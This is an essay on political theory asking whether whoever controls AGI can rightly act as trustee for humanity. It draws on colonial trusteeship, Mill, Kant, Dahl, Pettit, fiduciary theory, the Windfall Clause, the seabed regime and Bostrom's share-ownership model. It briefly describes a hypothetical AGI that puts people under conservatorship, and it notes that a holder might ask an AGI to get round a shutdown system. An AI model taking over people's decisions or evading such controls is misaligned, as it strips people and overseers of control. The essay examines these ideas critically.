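The political theorist William Bain, in *The idea of trusteeship in international society*, studied the East India Company, the partition of Africa, the League's mandates and the UN trust territories. He found the same relationship in all of them. Those who were supposedly fit to rule governed in the interest of people who were supposedly incapable of it, and instructed them in the meantime. Against a trustee for humanity, the objection would run as follows:

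1. A trustee acts for people who supposedly cannot judge or act for themselves.
2. The trustee decides whether they can, and when that changes.
3. The trustee therefore stands above them, however kind it is.
4. Adults are one another's equals, so nobody may put them in that position without their agreement.

This objection doesn't apply to the uncle who manages his niece's money, because she is only eight and her mother chose the age at which the trust would end.

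The first premise isn't true of every trust. A pension fund holds money for nurses and engineers who can judge for themselves. They let a trustee invest for them because it saves thousands of people from doing the same work. But they have written terms, and they can go to court if the trustee breaks them. A company that compared humanity to these pensioners would have to explain why humanity can't also have written terms and enforce them in court. If it answered that most people don't understand AGI well enough, it would be accepting the first premise.

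### Mill's exception and Kant's answer

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave a classic argument against paternalism and also a classic excuse for it. He argued that society may force an adult to do something only to prevent harm to others, never just for the adult's own good. But he excluded children and what he called backward societies. He considered despotism legitimate "in dealing with barbarians, provided the end be their improvement", and only if it did improve them. The exception would end once people could improve through free and equal discussion.

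John Stuart Mill thought people were ready for liberty once they could be improved by free and equal discussion, but British officials both set that standard and judged whether Indians met it. In 1823, the year Mill joined the East India Company as a clerk, the Bengali writer Rammohun Roy and other Indians petitioned against new restrictions on the press. They were showing the ability that Mill later asked for, but the restrictions stayed in place.

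Mill also doubted that British voters could govern India well. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he warned that they knew little about the country and would listen mostly to British settlers there. People in Kenya would have the same problem with an AGI controlled by American voters. Mill's remedy was to give more power to professional administrators, who at least knew the subject. An AI company could make the same argument for giving more power to its engineers.

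Immanuel Kant rejected paternal government in a 1793 essay on theory and practice. Under such a government, the ruler cares for his subjects as a father cares for young children, and they must wait for him to decide how they should be happy. Kant called this "the greatest despotism thinkable". People disagree about what happiness is, and he thought each person may pursue it in their own way as long as they leave others the same freedom. A ruler who chooses one kind of happiness for everyone takes that freedom away, even if he chooses well.

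In the same essay, Kant denied the vote to women and to men who worked as servants. But he opposed conquest in the name of civilisation. *Sovereign Trusteeship and Empire* (Fitzmaurice, 2015) quotes his 1795 complaint that for Europeans, visiting a foreign people was "tantamount to conquering them".

His argument is weaker against a holder of AGI that gives people something nearly all of them want, such as a malaria vaccine they are free to refuse, and stronger when the holder must choose between things that people rank differently. Some people would want AGI to do their jobs, while others would want to keep theirs, and one policy may not satisfy both groups.

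### Readiness and the vote of 1960

Bain's *Between Anarchy and Society* gives a sympathetic history of trusteeship but concludes that it belongs to "a mode of conduct that is imperial by nature", which surprised Lang (2004) in a review of the book. Bain thinks we must respect people because they are human, whether or not respect also produces peace or wealth. On this view, a trustee cannot excuse unequal standing by pointing to good results.

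The United Nations governed Kosovo and East Timor after the wars there. In *In Praise of Folly*, Bain (2006) objects that supporters of such missions try to protect human rights by suspending one of them, the right not to be coerced without consent.

East Timor is a difficult case for Bain. In August 1999 more than three-quarters of its voters chose independence from Indonesia, and militias then destroyed much of the territory. The UN governed it from that October until May 2002. Timorese leaders complained that foreign officials left them out of decisions, which supports Bain's view. But they had wanted the UN to come, and it handed over power in less than three years. Bain's theory puts the UN administration in the same class as Leopold's Congo, which leaves out most of what mattered to the people involved.

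Many newly independent governments shared Bain's suspicion of rulers who judge whether their subjects are ready for self-government. On 14 December 1960 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 1514, which 43 African and Asian states had sponsored. Its third paragraph says that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". The fifth calls for immediate steps to transfer power in all dependent territories, without conditions.

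The United Nations' *Declaration on Granting Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* records the debate. Britain's delegate argued that each territory was different. Twenty-nine of those under British rule had fewer than a million people, and 14 had fewer than 100,000, and he thought they needed to consider their future carefully. Australia cited the physical difficulty of developing New Guinea. The Soviet Union, by contrast, wanted every colony to be independent by the end of 1961, but the Assembly rejected this by 47 votes to 29.

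The resolution passed by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions. All the abstaining states except the Dominican Republic were governing dependent territories at the time. The former Belgian Congo had collapsed into conflict that summer, so the delegates knew how badly a poorly prepared independence could go. They could support the resolution without believing that every people was ready, as long as they saw that a ruler who gains by staying can always claim that its subjects need more preparation.

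Britain had a point about small territories, some of which later chose to remain linked to a larger state. But the resolution allowed for this by letting peoples "freely determine their political status", including by keeping some of the old arrangement.

### Dahl on guardians and Pettit on kind masters

In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the American political scientist Robert Dahl argued that before we should let guardians rule, they would need to know what is good for people, know how to achieve it, and reliably want to do so. According to Rost's summary in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), Dahl concluded that these demands are practically impossible to satisfy and that no identifiable group has shown it can meet them.

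Dahl had earlier applied this to nuclear war, arguing in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that Americans had in effect handed decisions about it to guardians. A physicist can estimate how many people a missile would kill, but she can't use physics to determine whether a government may threaten to kill them.

Decisions about AGI would involve the same mixture. Suppose engineers knew that releasing a new system would save a million lives a year but had a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. They could report both numbers accurately, but they would have no special authority on whether to accept the risk, how to count future generations, or whether people who would gain nothing from the system should have to share the danger.

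Everyone relies on experts, but that doesn't put them under guardianship. Dahl argued that people can delegate decisions and still keep final control. A passenger lets a pilot fly the plane, but she picked the destination and can fly with somebody else next time.

A holder of AGI might claim that its system will supply the knowledge that human guardians lacked. Rost grants that a superintelligent AI that governed directly might appear to meet Dahl's demand for knowledge. But such a system would not solve the problem of virtue for a company or state that controls it, because excellent advice is just as useful to someone who wants to enrich himself. Even wisdom and good will together might not confer a right to rule. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that whoever knows best therefore has the right to give orders.

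The philosopher Philip Pettit makes an objection that applies even if the guardian has a good character. His *Republicanism* (1997) defines freedom as the absence of domination, and one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices at will. A slave whose kind master lets her do as she likes all day is still unfree, because she needs his permission and has to keep him in a good mood.

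Pettit does not object to all interference. In a later example, a man who drinks too much gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells her to return it only at a day's notice. When he demands a whisky that night and she refuses, she interferes with him, but on terms that he set and can change. A state can be in the friend's position if its citizens share control over it equally. By this standard, a company that gave everyone on Earth free use of AGI would still dominate them if it could cut off anyone it chose.

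Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter, two defenders of the more traditional view of freedom, reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If the master will certainly never interfere, they think there is little the slave cannot do. They might add that Canadians live next to a much stronger country and do not usually feel enslaved. This is a reasonable worry about Pettit's definition, but it is less reassuring about AGI, because it is hard to be certain that a company will never interfere when its chief executive, owners and finances can all change within a few years.

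Dependence could also make people less capable, so that they really do need a guardian. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines an AGI that sincerely acts in humanity's interest and places everyone under a kind of conservatorship, the legal arrangement for adults who cannot manage their own affairs. People hand over more and more decisions because the AGI makes them better, and they lose the skill of deciding. Krook's guardian is the AGI itself, but the same loss could occur if a company or state controlled the AGI. He goes too far when he says that no reward can compensate for lost autonomy. Many parents would give up much of their own to cure a sick child, although that does not entitle anyone else to make the trade for them.

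### The fiduciary reply

Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent's *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016) rejects the objection's first premise by treating the state as a fiduciary without treating its people as incompetent. Even a skilled surgeon needs a colleague to take out her own appendix. Similarly, even a wise citizen cannot pass laws for her neighbours or judge her own lawsuit. Nobody would be secure if private people held those powers, so the state holds them on everyone's behalf.

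A state that acts as a trustee must therefore treat everyone as an equal. Criddle and Fox-Decent take this from Kant's idea that each person has an equal right to freedom from other people's arbitrary choices. The state has to use its powers for public purposes, treat people even-handedly, give proper regard to their interests and never use them as mere instruments. A regime of slavery or racial discrimination has no claim to authority, so on this account the colonial powers betrayed the idea of a trust. The state also owes this duty to foreigners. If it turns away a refugee, for instance, it owes her a hearing and a justification.

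Under fiduciary theory, a government that held AGI could not experiment on foreigners to protect its own citizens, and it would have to justify any refusal to share AGI in terms that treated the people it refused as equals. Rost reads the theory as also requiring that the arrangement remain revocable, even though the people under it need not have chosen the fiduciary. A private company would have trouble using the theory to justify its control of AGI, because the theory explains the authority of public institutions and does not give companies that authority.

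Critics say that the theory sets standards for how a ruler should behave but doesn't establish his right to rule. A considerate occupying army might meet those standards. A Scot who wants independence probably won't change her mind if she learns that London governs her fairly, because her complaint is about who governs. The theory may even strengthen rulers, who can cite their duties as proof of their right to rule. Seth Davis adds that the duty to foreigners comes more from Criddle and Fox-Decent's cosmopolitan morality than from fiduciary law.

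In *Sovereignty as Trusteeship and Indigenous Peoples*, Fox-Decent and Dahlman accept that the trusteeship model enabled paternalistic colonial policies, but argue that it is not irreparably colonial. Defenders of the model can fairly reply that colonial rulers broke their trust, and that a trustee's misconduct doesn't discredit trusteeship itself. But colonised peoples needed the power to refuse a ruler at the start, and judging him disloyal afterwards does not give them that power.

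In *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2015) argues that a state owes something to people who are affected by its decisions but have no vote in it. He gives three reasons: peoples cannot govern themselves if decisions made abroad shape their lives, all individuals have equal moral worth, and each state has to justify keeping part of an earth that belongs to everyone. For the last reason, he recalls Cicero's comparison of the world to a theatre, where a spectator has a right to his seat only while the show lasts.

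Suppose the US government were considering a ban on exporting a medical AI system. Under Benvenisti's minimal duties, it could still put Americans first, but it would have to hear from Kenyan officials and patients, take their interests into account, and let Kenya have the system if Americans would lose nothing by it.

Benvenisti takes the charge of paternalism seriously. He argues that redistributing money to poor foreigners, or imposing human rights on them from outside, treats them "as objects rather than as agents", so he emphasises giving them a voice. He also quotes C. S. Lewis's warning about a tyranny "sincerely exercised for the good of its victims". Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century jurist, invoked trusteeship to defend settling land that its inhabitants supposedly did not need. Benvenisti keeps the word partly because its history puts people on guard against abuse, whereas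 "stewardship", the word Anthropic's prospectus applies to its founders, sounds innocent. "We should not trust our trustees", he writes, and he puts the burden of proof on them.

Fitzmaurice answers that the principles behind Benvenisti's theory have been used to excuse power as well as to limit it. Europeans appealed to human fellowship, the efficient use of land and the protection of others to justify empire, and developed these ideas partly for that purpose. Telling the two uses apart therefore requires close attention to who is invoking the principles and for what purpose.

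There is also a practical weakness, because the state decides what counts as costless. The Kenyans could attend every hearing and lose every time, as many petitioners from the trust territories did. A right to be heard makes them more than objects of charity, but it falls well short of the shared control that Pettit asks for.

### Keeping a dangerous thing

A defender of trusteeship can also deny that whoever holds AGI would be acting as anyone's guardian. *A trust-based argument against paternalism* uses the usual definition, on which a restriction is paternalistic if it serves the restricted person's own good, but not if it protects others. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, keep the world's known stocks of smallpox virus under World Health Organization inspection. They refuse to hand out the virus, however capable the person asking, because it could kill other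 people, so they are not acting as guardians of those they refuse.

Governments have long accepted that a people's right to run its own affairs does not include a right to every weapon. Many of the governments that backed Resolution 1514, which gave peoples that right to run their own affairs, supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty eight years later. OpenAI made a similar decision in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model, mainly because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released the model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

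Rulers have abused this argument too. Fitzmaurice quotes a 1610 pamphlet in which the Virginia Company, which was colonising North America, defended war against the people who lived there. It cited Plato for the view that it is no injustice "to take a sword out the hand of a mad man". But the colonists decided who was mad, and they were the ones who had arrived with an army. Anyone who claims to be guarding something dangerous therefore needs evidence both that it is dangerous and that it is safer with them than with the people they take it from.

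AGI also differs from smallpox because nearly everyone would want to use it. The comparison would work if AGI's holder locked it up and never used it, but the companies and governments that want to hold AGI promise to do a great deal with it. Three of the decisions they would face would bring them much closer to acting as people's guardians.

The first is access. Refusing to help someone design a pathogen protects others, but refusing to discuss a risky medical treatment with an adult because she might make a bad choice is paternalism in the ordinary sense. The same company makes both kinds of rule, often for the same product. Altman acknowledged the difference in October 2025, when he defended a plan to relax ChatGPT's limits for adults. He wrote that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world", though the company still decided where the limits would be.

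Paying people an income would give the holder of AGI more power over them. Suppose AGI did most paid work and its holder sent everyone a monthly payment. The holder would be acting like a strict parent if it stopped paying anyone who gambled or dropped out of school. Even if it attached no conditions, people who lived on the money would have to worry that the payments might stop if they annoyed the holder.

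Protection may be the hardest of the three to keep within limits. A holder might use AGI to stop cyberattacks and engineered plagues, which isn't paternalistic because it protects people from others. But to do this well, the holder might have to watch every large data centre and prevent anyone else from building AGI. It would then have something like police power over people who had no part in choosing it.

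Control of AGI can begin as custody of a dangerous technology, but it becomes power over people if the holder also distributes what they need to live. Someone who guards the only well in a desert town governs the town, even if he took the job to stop people from poisoning the water. The laboratories that store smallpox don't have this kind of power because nobody depends on them for the virus.

Such power can be objectionable without being paternalistic, and people would be no better off if its holder stopped being paternalistic by ceasing to care about them. If an American company denied Kenyans a medical system in order to favour American hospitals, it would be pursuing its own interest without making any claim about what was good for Kenyans. Pettit's objection would still apply, because the company could do as it pleased with something Kenyans needed.

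Even without a trustee, not everyone would get their own choice. If companies released AGI for anyone to use, people who wanted no AGI would have to live with consequences they hadn't agreed to. If governments banned it, patients waiting for a cure could object that they weren't consulted. This weakens the fourth premise, since some people will live under a decision they rejected whatever happens. It also leaves the company or state that builds AGI with no special claim to decide.

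### AI companies as empires

In *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao makes the charge against the large AI companies by comparing them to colonial empires. She argues that they take resources that belong to others, such as writers' and artists' work for training data, and land, power and water for data centres. They also rely on badly paid workers in poorer countries to label data and filter out disturbing material. Hao interviewed such workers in Kenya and elsewhere. In her account, the companies also influence what the public knows about AI by employing or funding so many of its researchers.

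She compares the promise of AGI for all humanity to the civilising mission, the claim that empires ruled other peoples to bring them progress. Each company also presents itself as the good empire that must win before an evil one does. She contrasts this with Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that built speech recognition for its language from recordings that speakers had agreed to give.

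One of Hao's most striking pieces of evidence was wrong. In November 2025, the writer Andy Masley showed that her book had overstated a planned Google data centre's water use in Chile, relative to the local population's, by a factor of thousands. Hao acknowledged the error, which came from confusing units. The error weakens her argument about water more than the comparison as a whole.

A broader worry is that the word "empire" loses its meaning when writers apply it too broadly. Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang made a similar complaint about "decolonization" in a 2012 essay. They said the word should mean returning Indigenous land but had become a metaphor for improving society in general.

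The comparison fails at several points. Hao herself grants that AI companies do not use the open violence of colonial rule. Leopold's agents took hostages until villagers brought in rubber, whereas people who dislike ChatGPT can stop using it. A data labeller in Nairobi may have few other jobs to choose from, but soldiers will not force her back to work if she quits. Copying a novel may reduce the author's sales, but she still has the novel, while the villagers lost the rubber they handed over.

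AI companies are also subject to courts that they do not control. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. By contrast, Chait Singh, the raja whom Warren Hastings drove from Benares, never got his money back. Unlike an empire, today's AI companies also do not govern people, and they cannot tax them, imprison them or stop them from leaving.

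AI companies can still make decisions for people who never became their customers, and Hao's comparison with empire is most useful in these cases. An illustrator cannot opt out of a model that has already learned from her drawings, and a town cannot easily avoid a data centre once a national government has approved it. In both cases the company can answer complaints by promising later benefits for everyone, as defenders of empire did.

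The comparison may also fit better or worse over time. The East India Company, chartered in 1600, spent most of its first 165 years as a trader, with a few fortified ports and some small wars. Many of the Indians who dealt with it could take their business elsewhere until 1765, when it acquired the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

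## Rules that could bind a trustee for humanity

Indian merchants had some leverage over the East India Company while they could take their business elsewhere, but they lost it once the Company governed them. AI companies today likewise depend on customers, investors, engineers and chipmakers. A company or state whose lead in AGI was so large that nobody could catch up with it or force it to do anything might need them much less. Anyone who wants a share of AGI's benefits therefore has to ask what would make the company or state share them once it had that lead.

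### The commitment problem

Suppose a company promises today to give away half of its profits from AGI. Until it has AGI, the promise costs nothing, and breaking it would upset the people the company depends on. Once it has AGI, keeping the promise might cost a trillion dollars a year. The company would then have the most reason to break it, and those people might have little power to punish the company if it did.

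A company's promise to share later raises what economists call a commitment problem. The problem can arise even if the company is sincere, because its directors may change their minds or lose their jobs. The promise is believable only if breaking it will still hurt the company when the company is strongest.

In the seventeenth century, nobody could make an English king repay a loan. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes how James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London in 1617, for one year at 10 per cent. At the end of the year he paid the interest but kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. He then paid no interest for several years. In 1624 the Crown cut the rate to 8 per cent, and it did not repay the principal until 1628. The courts were little help to lenders, because the king paid the judges and could dismiss them.

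North and Weingast note that rulers often broke their agreements during major wars. A king who hopes to borrow again has a reason to protect his reputation, but a king fighting for survival cares little about the loans he may want in ten years. A government that believed it was in a race for AGI might also care little about its reputation, and the winner might expect never to need a loan again.

In 1688 Parliament's supporters drove out James II, and William and Mary took the throne under new rules. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and Parliament represented people with wealth to protect. Parliament could also audit royal spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him. Parliament could credibly threaten to remove a king who ignored these rules, because its side had already removed two. In return, Parliament voted enough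 taxes to pay the government's bills, which gave the king less reason to break the rules.

In 1694 a group of lenders formed the Bank of England, which handled the government's loans. If the government had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments, and the government would have damaged its main source of credit.

Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to 3 per cent in the 1730s. William could borrow enough to fight an expensive war against France because he had given up the power to cheat his lenders.

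Other economists doubt that the new rules worked so well. Sussman and Yafeh, in *Constitutions and Commitment*, which criticises the earlier paper of the same title, find that lenders kept demanding a high risk premium on British debt for decades after 1688. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, argues that adding people with a veto is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a government's promise to repay credible. Most members of Parliament owned land, and they could have lowered their own taxes by defaulting on the debt. Lenders were safer when the Whigs were in power because the Whig coalition included them. In France in 1715, one proposal for limited government was meant to make it easier to repudiate the king's debts.

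Stasavage's point matters for AI companies that give an independent board a veto. The board's members may be honest and careful, but they lose nothing personally if the company stops sharing its gains, whereas England's lenders would have lost their savings. Those lenders, however, protected only themselves, and the poor people whose taxes paid the interest had no veto.

The English solution depended on the king continuing to need money that other people controlled. A holder of AGI might not continue to need anything comparable. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe describes a related tension in *Stable Agreements*. The prospect that AI will radically shift power is the reason to make agreements early, but it also makes them hard to write, because nobody knows what the world will look like when they take effect.

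### A fixed share of the gains

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies sign an early, binding promise to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could explain them. The donation rate would rise in steps, as with an income tax, as a company's profits grew relative to the world's total output.

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It would owe the following:

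| Part of the profit | Amount in that part | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of world output | $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| From 0.1% to 1% | $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| Above 1% | $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Total | $5,000 billion | | $488.12 billion |

The rate would reach 50 per cent only on profits above a tenth of world output. The company in the example would give away just under 10 per cent of its profit. If ten billion people were alive in 2060 and shared the money equally, each would get about $49 that year. That could matter a lot to a poor family, but it would not replace anyone's wages.

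The promise has a low expected cost if a company makes it early. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that for a company with a 1 per cent chance of such profits, the expected cost in 2019 was about $650 million. Discounting at a flat 10 per cent a year from 2060 gives nearer $1 billion, which is still modest for a company with that chance. Signing early is also easier to defend legally. American courts judge a company's gift by what its directors knew when they agreed to it, so a board can defend a promise that will probably cost nothing, but would find it much harder to justify giving away trillions once they were arriving.

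The low rate on the second part of the profit also means the company would begin with fairly small payments, so outsiders could see whether it paid them before it owed hundreds of billions.

In a 2020 critique, later published in the forum post *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike objected that a company with $11 trillion in annual profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause for a single year. That figure is too high for the schedule above, under which the company would owe about $1.7 trillion in the 2060 example, but avoiding even that payment would justify very large legal fees.

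The company might not have to break the law. It could spend its earnings on more computers for decades and report little profit. It could also sell AGI's services cheaply to its owners' other businesses. The three governments that ran Nauru did something similar when they sold its phosphate to themselves at cost.

Even a clear breach might be hard to remedy. A post by a law student, *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, warns that a court might order the company to pay damages instead of making it keep its promise. If a charity had signed the contract on humanity's behalf, the company could argue that the charity itself had lost very little. The student suggests promising a special class of shares instead of cash, because courts are more willing to order someone to hand over something the other side cannot buy elsewhere.

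Whoever signed the contract with the company could enforce the clause in court, as long as a government enforced the court's rulings. A company with a decisive commercial lead might still have to obey a judge who could freeze its bank accounts. But if the company could defy its government, or if the government held AGI itself, the contract would be worth little. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause alone probably cannot stop a company determined to flout it.

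To have a chance of working, the contract would need a named recipient with enough money to sue, auditors who could see the accounts, and rules against moving profits elsewhere, all in place before the profits came in. It should also be hard to renegotiate. OpenAI's old cap on investors' returns was a similar promise, and OpenAI removed it with the agreement of the nonprofit that was supposed to receive the excess.

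### What OpenAI's stake comes to per person

The OpenAI Foundation now has shares instead of a claim on everything above the cap. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion on 31 December 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). About $140.2 billion of this was equity and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares. The total was about $20 for each of the roughly 8.3 billion people alive.

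The figure would be higher at the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in late 2026. The foundation held 26 per cent of the company in October 2025. OpenAI then raised $122 billion in March 2026 at an $852 billion valuation, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. If all of that money bought new shares and the foundation bought none, its stake would have fallen to about 22 per cent.

| | Total | Per living person |
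|---|---|---|
| Equity and share rights, end of 2025 | $167 billion | $20 |
| 22% of OpenAI at $1.25 trillion | about $279 billion | $34 |
| Grants approved in about eight months of 2026 | $1 billion | 12 cents |
| Grants in 2025 | $41 million | half a cent |

The third figure comes from 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the foundation's finances. The report also says the foundation had paid out several hundred million dollars of the $1 billion.

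Nobody can spend the $34 unless the foundation finds buyers for its shares, and selling a large block would probably lower the price. The foundation cannot rely on dividends either, because OpenAI is using up cash. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the company was on track to burn $45 billion that year and another $40 billion the next. The valuation can also change quickly. OpenAI had earlier hoped for $1.4 trillion, according to Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*, a difference of about $4 per person.

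The foundation also has no duty to give any particular person anything. Spending $1 billion on vaccines or research could do far more good than giving everyone 12 cents, and few charities would divide their money that way. But people who receive equal payments can tell whether they got what the trustee owed them, while under a grant programme the foundation makes that judgement.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California can go to court if OpenAI's foundation wastes its shares or gives them up in breach of the conditions they negotiated. They would depend on American courts and police to enforce a judgment against OpenAI if it had a decisive lead in AGI. A rule requiring the foundation to keep a minimum percentage stake and pay out a fixed part of its wealth each year would also have to be in place before OpenAI gained that lead. OpenAI will have less reason to accept such a rule as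 its shares become more valuable.

### Legal title for mankind

Governments have created one body that holds property for all of humanity. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that the deep seabed should belong to everyone. Parts of it contain potato-sized lumps of nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Governments adopted his idea in the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention.

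Article 137 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea bars any state from claiming the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and any state, company or person from appropriating it. The rights to its minerals are "vested in mankind as a whole", and the International Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf. Under Article 140, mining must benefit everyone, with particular attention to developing countries and peoples without self-government, and the Authority must share the financial benefits fairly.

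This is much closer to a real trust than anything an AI company has offered. The trustee was appointed by treaty and owns no mining business, and about 170 parties can question its officials.

The convention also addresses the commitment problem. A company from a rich country that wants to explore for these lumps has to propose an area large enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The Authority then chooses one half and reserves it for developing countries or for its own future mining company, the Enterprise. The company doesn't know which half it will keep, so it has a reason to divide the area evenly. It gives up the other half while it still needs permission, so nobody has to trust it to pay later.

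The United States refused to sign the convention in 1982. The original terms required companies to sell their technology to the Enterprise, limited production to protect mines on land, and made member states help pay for the Enterprise's first mine. In 1994, governments agreed to drop all three. The Enterprise would start mining through joint ventures, the United States would have a guaranteed seat on the Authority's Council if it joined, and groups of countries with particular interests, such as large consumers of the metals, could block the Council's decisions. Poorer countries accepted these weaker terms to attract the states with the money and technology. Most rich countries then joined, but the United States, the most powerful of them, stayed out because its Senate never approved the convention.

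The Authority has not distributed any money from mining, because nobody has yet mined the area commercially. Companies with exploration contracts have paid for people from developing countries to train as scientists and engineers. By the end of 2025 the Authority's members had not agreed on rules for commercial mining or on how to divide the proceeds.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for deep-sea mining under a 1980 American law, including in areas that the Authority administers. Five days later an American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for permission to mine in the Pacific. Through companies sponsored by Tonga and Nauru, the firm already held exploration rights from the Authority in areas reserved for developing countries. In January 2026 American officials adopted a rule that let companies apply for exploration and mining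 rights at the same time.

The US government argues that it never joined the convention and that mining is one of the freedoms of the high seas. The Authority and many governments, including China's, reply that the ban on taking the seabed's minerals without the Authority's permission binds every state.

No court can settle this without American consent, but the convention's members can refuse to recognise ownership of metal mined without the Authority's approval. That could affect The Metals Company, which has planned to process its lumps in Japan, a member. The Authority could also decline to renew the company's existing contracts.

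A state with a decisive lead in AGI might have less to fear from a boycott. Japan can buy its nickel elsewhere, but a country that refused AGI's services might fall behind its neighbours and do without new medicines. A boycott would hurt the countries taking part more than the state that controls AGI.

An authority for AGI would therefore need the United States and China as members before either had such a lead. It would also need control over something physical. Companies already own the chips and models they use to build AI, whereas nobody owned the seabed when governments gave it to mankind. Governments could copy the seabed's reserved areas by making companies hand over half of each new data centre to the authority as it was built. The authority would still depend on those companies for new models and replacement chips unless it had its own engineers and suppliers.

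### Shares in place of promises

The philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers to let people buy shares in the company that builds AGI. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) describes a world in which one or more AGI companies sell shares to investors everywhere, including in rival countries, and follow the rules of the government where they are based. In one version there is a single American company, and any one country's holding is limited to perhaps 20 per cent. Bostrom thinks the situation in 2025 already roughly resembled his model.

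A shareholder has some advantages over the beneficiary of a promise. She can sell her shares, and courts already know how to enforce her rights under company law. Bostrom also hopes that politicians and wealthy people who own shares will oppose any government that tries to seize the company. England's lenders protected the national debt because they similarly had money at stake.

He suggests further protection against seizure. Governments could promise in treaties not to nationalise the company, and the company could place some of its data centres abroad, where foreign governments could take them if the United States broke its promise. Foreign governments might also hold keys to a shutdown system inside the American data centres. For example, if nine countries each sent a regular coded message and the computers ran only while at least four messages arrived, six countries would have to stop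 sending messages to shut the computers down.

The shutdown system is the only measure here that is supposed to work directly against a holder with a decisive lead. It would have to be installed in every important data centre beforehand, in a form the holder could not remove. A government with AGI could quietly build new data centres without the system, or ask the AGI to find a way around it. The US government is also unlikely to let foreigners switch off computers that its armed forces use. Foreign data centres have a similar weakness, since seizing them would achieve little if the company could run its best models at home.

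The most serious objection to Bostrom's model is that people without savings would own nothing. He accepts that people in poorer countries "would have very little influence per person", but asks what the realistic alternatives are. If the US government took over AGI and every American had an equal stake, the other 95.8 per cent of the world's people would have none. He compares the two arrangements using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. He gets about 0.96 for the American project and estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, so his model is more equal on this measure.

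The comparison doesn't show who gains. A Kenyan with no savings would have nothing in either case, while an American waitress with no savings would have an equal stake in the national project and none in Bostrom's company. The lower figure comes mostly from including people abroad who can already afford shares, and it measures wealth more than control. In Bostrom's illustration, founders and other important parties could hold shares with 1,000 votes each, while some of the shares open to everyone carry only one vote.

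Bostrom replies that governments around the world would tax shareholders' gains and spend the money on their citizens, and that pension funds, charities and state investment funds could buy shares for people who have none. These purchases would help where such funds exist and their managers are honest. But Kenya's government, for example, could decide, perhaps rightly, to spend the money on hospitals that year rather than on shares.

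Giving everyone shares for free would answer the objection better, but people who need cash would be tempted to sell them at once. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many of them sold their vouchers very cheaply to buyers who grew rich. The rules might therefore have to ban sales of the shares for some years.

Somebody would also have to pay for the shares, and the price would depend on when they were bought. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a tenth of OpenAI would cost $125 billion, or about $15 for each living person, which a group of rich governments could afford. If AGI made the company worth a hundred times as much, that stake would cost $12.5 trillion, and the world's poor would have to rely on the owners to give it away.
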